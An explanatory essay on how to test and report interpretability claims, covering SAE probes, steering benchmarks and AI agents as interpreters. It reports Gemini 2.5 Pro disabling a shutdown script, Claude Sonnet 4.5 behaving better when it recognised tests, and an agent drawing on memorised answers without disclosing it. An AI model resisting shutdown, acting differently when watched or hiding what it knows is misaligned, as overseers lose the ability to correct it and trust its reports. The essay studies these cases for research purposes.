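| inneratom-ai | Larger dense models need more neurons for each prediction | The trend disappears under another reasonable measure of damage |

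Only the Dallas circuit comes close to supporting the strongest kind of claim, about how several jobs fit together, and it covers one type of question. None of the studies justifies trusting a particular neuron's label without testing it. Even if 90% of poles have one job, the available description of that job may be wrong, as the "John" neuron shows.

The 90% figure still needs an outside test, and inneratom-ai says it is working on a labelling study. A fair study would draw poles at random from several models, including dense ones, and fix in advance how weak an activation has to be before raters can ignore it. With 400 poles per model, the sampling error on a share of 90% is about three percentage points either way.

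The raters should also see fake poles, each made by mixing excerpts from two unrelated neurons, without knowing which poles are fake. Suppose they say that 90% of the real poles have one job, but say the same of 40% of the fakes. If they always recognise a genuine single job and are fooled by real mixtures as often as by fake ones, the true share s satisfies

0.90 = s + 0.40 × (1 − s)

which gives 83%. If the fakes passed 80% of the time, the same 90% would imply a true share of only 50%.

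## Checking usefulness and reporting the result

A label can be correct and still be of no use. Suppose the date neuron fired on every date and on nothing else. Someone who wanted to find the dates in a text could still use an ordinary search, without running a language model. The last test of an explanation is therefore whether it lets someone do something they couldn't do with a simpler method. This test matters more for SAEs than for most methods, because they take a lot of compute to train.

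### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test in March 2025. They tried to tell from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had made the model comply. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained.

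They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included jailbreaks and disguises that the training data lacked. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe that reads the whole activation can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

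The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse. SAE probes with about twenty features could fit the training data and handle new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where they should have had the advantage. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

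The SAEs lost information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, scores fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent also may not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a misleading clue in the training data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before comparing the probes. That presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' contribution.

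The team lowered the priority of SAE research but kept SAEs as one of its tools. It did not think its own result alone was enough to justify the change, but several other groups had reported similar failures.

### More tasks, and a later result in favour of SAEs

One of those groups was Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the candidates. An SAE probe came first in validation on 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce or unbalanced.

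This design avoids the easy mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will often beat a single baseline by luck. The study isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added a second task, steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

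| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It takes very little computation and beat the labelled SAE feature at both detection and steering. But when Wu and colleagues used examples to choose a feature from the same SAE, they closed about 90% of the gap in detection. So most of the SAE's poor detection score came from bad labels, which they acknowledge as part of the explanation. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Counting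 words, which uses no activations, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, so a high detection score here is only weak evidence about what is inside the model.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels by looking for SAE features that were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a given topic, such as "baseball". With the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, SAE steering on several forums came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, though prompting was still better. This shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well, which the earlier average had hidden. But they kept only the best matches, so an SAE may still have no good feature for the particular concept a developer needs.

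### Practical tasks as a check on researchers

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind now makes such tasks central to its work. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with few active features. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what lowering it made possible. The team learned more by trying to use SAEs for something.

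It therefore recommends choosing a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models whose outcome would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards a larger goal. The task could be to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or just to predict the effect of an intervention. It need not be a product or a benchmark. The team thinks proxy tasks keep researchers from fooling themselves, because an explanation that its discoverer finds beautiful can still fail the task.

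The team also advises trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. This looked like resistance to shutdown. The researchers were able to investigate it without examining activations. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

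### Useful for the wrong reason

Success at a task supports an explanation only when the method would probably have failed if the explanation were false. ROME's successful edits, for example, were poor evidence about where a model stored a fact.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a more consequential case. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, but the model had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They concluded that the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The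 paper raises this possibility but calls it unlikely here. Researchers could check by subtracting the direction on prompts that the model shows no sign of recognising as tests. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, the original conclusion would be doubtful.

A proxy task can also stop representing the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review, objects that the team never explains how to notice them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that once a field measures both understanding and performance, performance crowds out understanding.

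*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. Gao compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran, so nobody can say when it will break again. He also wants measurable progress, but he wants to measure understanding, for example by testing whether causal scrubbing leaves a model's performance intact. He says every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations unreliable.

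Another objection is that basic science can take a long time to become useful. A commenter on the pragmatic proposal asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it. But the team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, and suggests that they pause after about two weeks to check whether a project is making progress.

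This dispute is mostly about which projects deserve people's time. Claims still need testing, since even a theory with no application can make a prediction that turns out wrong. Failure at a practical task doesn't refute an explanation either. The date neuron might really fire on dates even though a text search finds them faster.

### The cost of too much scepticism

Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, argues against dismissing the whole field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He is willing to doubt individual results, and called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. But he has watched researchers write off neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning, all of which later became central to AI. He worries about steering people away from work that turns out to matter, and prefers to judge claims one at a time.

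He argues that large networks can be understood because people built them, they are closed, deterministic systems, and biologists study harder systems without giving up. As evidence that interpretability has improved models, he points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a rival to the transformer. He also credits interpretability with the study of how models represent word order, which helped make long inputs possible. He is counting a lot of informal analysis as interpretability, and a sceptic about SAEs or circuits could accept all of it.

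His examples of vindicated fields are also selective, because most ideas that were rightly dismissed have been forgotten. The examples show that dismissing a field can be a serious mistake, but not how often dismissals are wrong.

Potts concedes the most on safety, where he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, without finding a circuit. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment came closer to a success story, though Nanda's team describes it as using a model's internals for control more than for understanding.

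Scepticism can also hold back work within a project, which is why Nanda warns against too much doubt during exploration. The SAE results show a similar risk for a whole method. Anyone who gave up on SAE steering because of its score of 0.165 in *AxBench* would have rejected the features along with their labels, and the labels turned out to be easier to fix. Smith and colleagues say of their own decision that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

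### Writing the result down

Readers often see only the sentence in the abstract, so its verb should match the experiment. The wording can follow the strengths of claim set out for the date neuron:

| Wording | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| "fires on dates" | In a random sample of text, the share of dates that activate the neuron and the share of its firings that are dates |
| "carries information about dates" | A probe's accuracy on held-out text, next to a control |
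| "is used for predicting numbers" | How the output changes after an intervention, compared with the same intervention on similar neurons |
| "computes whether a number comes next" | Interventions on what the neuron reads and writes, with results that named rival explanations got wrong |

"Encodes" and "represents" could mean almost any of these, so a paper that uses them should say which it means.

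Even a standard name for a component can be too broad. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". Across 150 ordinary texts, the head paid most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The name may fit the sentences in the original study, but a reader would expect it to apply more widely.

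Researchers can show chosen examples if they explain how they chose them and print random ones beside them. If a figure shows the ten strongest activations, a second panel of the same size can show ten drawn from the rest of the range. Researchers should also report how many neurons, layers and labels they searched, because readers need those numbers to correct for multiple comparisons.

An average score needs a similar explanation. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 9,900 have clear descriptions that score 0.9, but each fires on only one token in 10,000. The other 100 have poor descriptions that score 0.1, and each fires on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.89, but on a typical token about 50 unclear features and one clear feature are active. If each feature is weighted by how often it fires, the average drops to 0.12. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

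Researchers should publish failures too. If twenty teams try a useless method and only the team with a lucky result writes it up, everyone else will read only about the success. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the study of 113 tasks, describes how something similar nearly happened within a single project. The researchers wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and kept finding promising results, but these disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline.

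For the date neuron, an overclaimed sentence might read:

> We discover a date neuron that encodes dates and drives the model's numerical predictions.

With invented results, a supported version would be:

> We searched 5,000 neurons for a response to dates and selected one. On held-out text it fired on 90% of date tokens, but only 15% of its firings were on dates. Replacing its activation with its mean lowered the logits of numbers after a month's name by 0.4 on average, more than the same replacement did for any of 99 similar neurons. In about a third of texts, however, the replacement raised those logits.

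The second version is longer and less exciting. Unlike the first, it shows that the neuron affects these predictions but would make a poor date detector.

### When AI agents write the explanations

AI agents can now propose an explanation, design experiments and revise the explanation without a person at each step. This makes explanations easy to produce, and most of the remaining work is finding out which ones are right.

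In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts each and asked them to find the best feature for each concept among 131,072 in an SAE. The agents wrote their own test sentences but could not see the texts used for the final evaluation. On selectivity, which measures how well a feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

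Some of the agents' experiments were very good. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that fired at 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25, and correctly rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". But when the concept was Portuguese text, the same model submitted a feature that had fired more strongly on an English sentence (4.5) than on its Portuguese translation (3.8). It had designed the right control but misread the result. Tan and colleagues often found such misreadings. A program that applies pass marks fixed in advance would have caught this mistake.

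Agents may also have memorised the answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the experts'. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. While working as the agent, it never mentioned that it already knew the circuit.

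To test whether the agent was relying on memory, the researchers gradually scrambled the results of its experiments. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the results were more than about 70% noise, so it was relying at least partly on the evidence. With less noise, it may have either inferred the pattern from the data or remembered it. Unpublished circuits would make a cleaner test. A simpler system that read one fixed set of results and ran no experiments agreed with the experts about as well as the agent did, so a long record of experiments doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

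The record is still valuable because it shows what the agent tried and discarded. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that links every hypothesis to specific tests and numerical results. The paper proposes using such systems to recheck whole collections of feature descriptions, such as Neuronpedia's. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* mentions agents that check people's work by comparing published findings with their code and data.

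*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants specifically to understand other models, scoring them on how well they predict a model's behaviour or the effects of interventions. It suggests rewarding them for claims that people can test. If an assistant produces 10,000 explanations, and people carefully check a random sample of 200 and find 30 wrong, then about 15% of all 10,000 are probably wrong, give or take five percentage points. That may be good enough for a search tool, but anyone relying on a particular explanation still has to test it.

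### Questions for a reader or reviewer

- What result would have counted against the claim, and did the researchers choose it before they looked?
- What is the strongest verb in the abstract, and which experiment supports it?
- How many components, labels and settings did they try before they arrived at this one?
- Do randomly drawn examples look like the ones in the figure?
- How well does the same method score on a random network, or on random directions in this one?
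- On how many inputs did the intervention have the opposite effect?
- Which other explanation would have passed the same tests?
- What is the best simple method for the same task, and did the researchers tune it as carefully as their own?
- If an AI agent did the work, could it have known the answer, and who checked its reading of the results?
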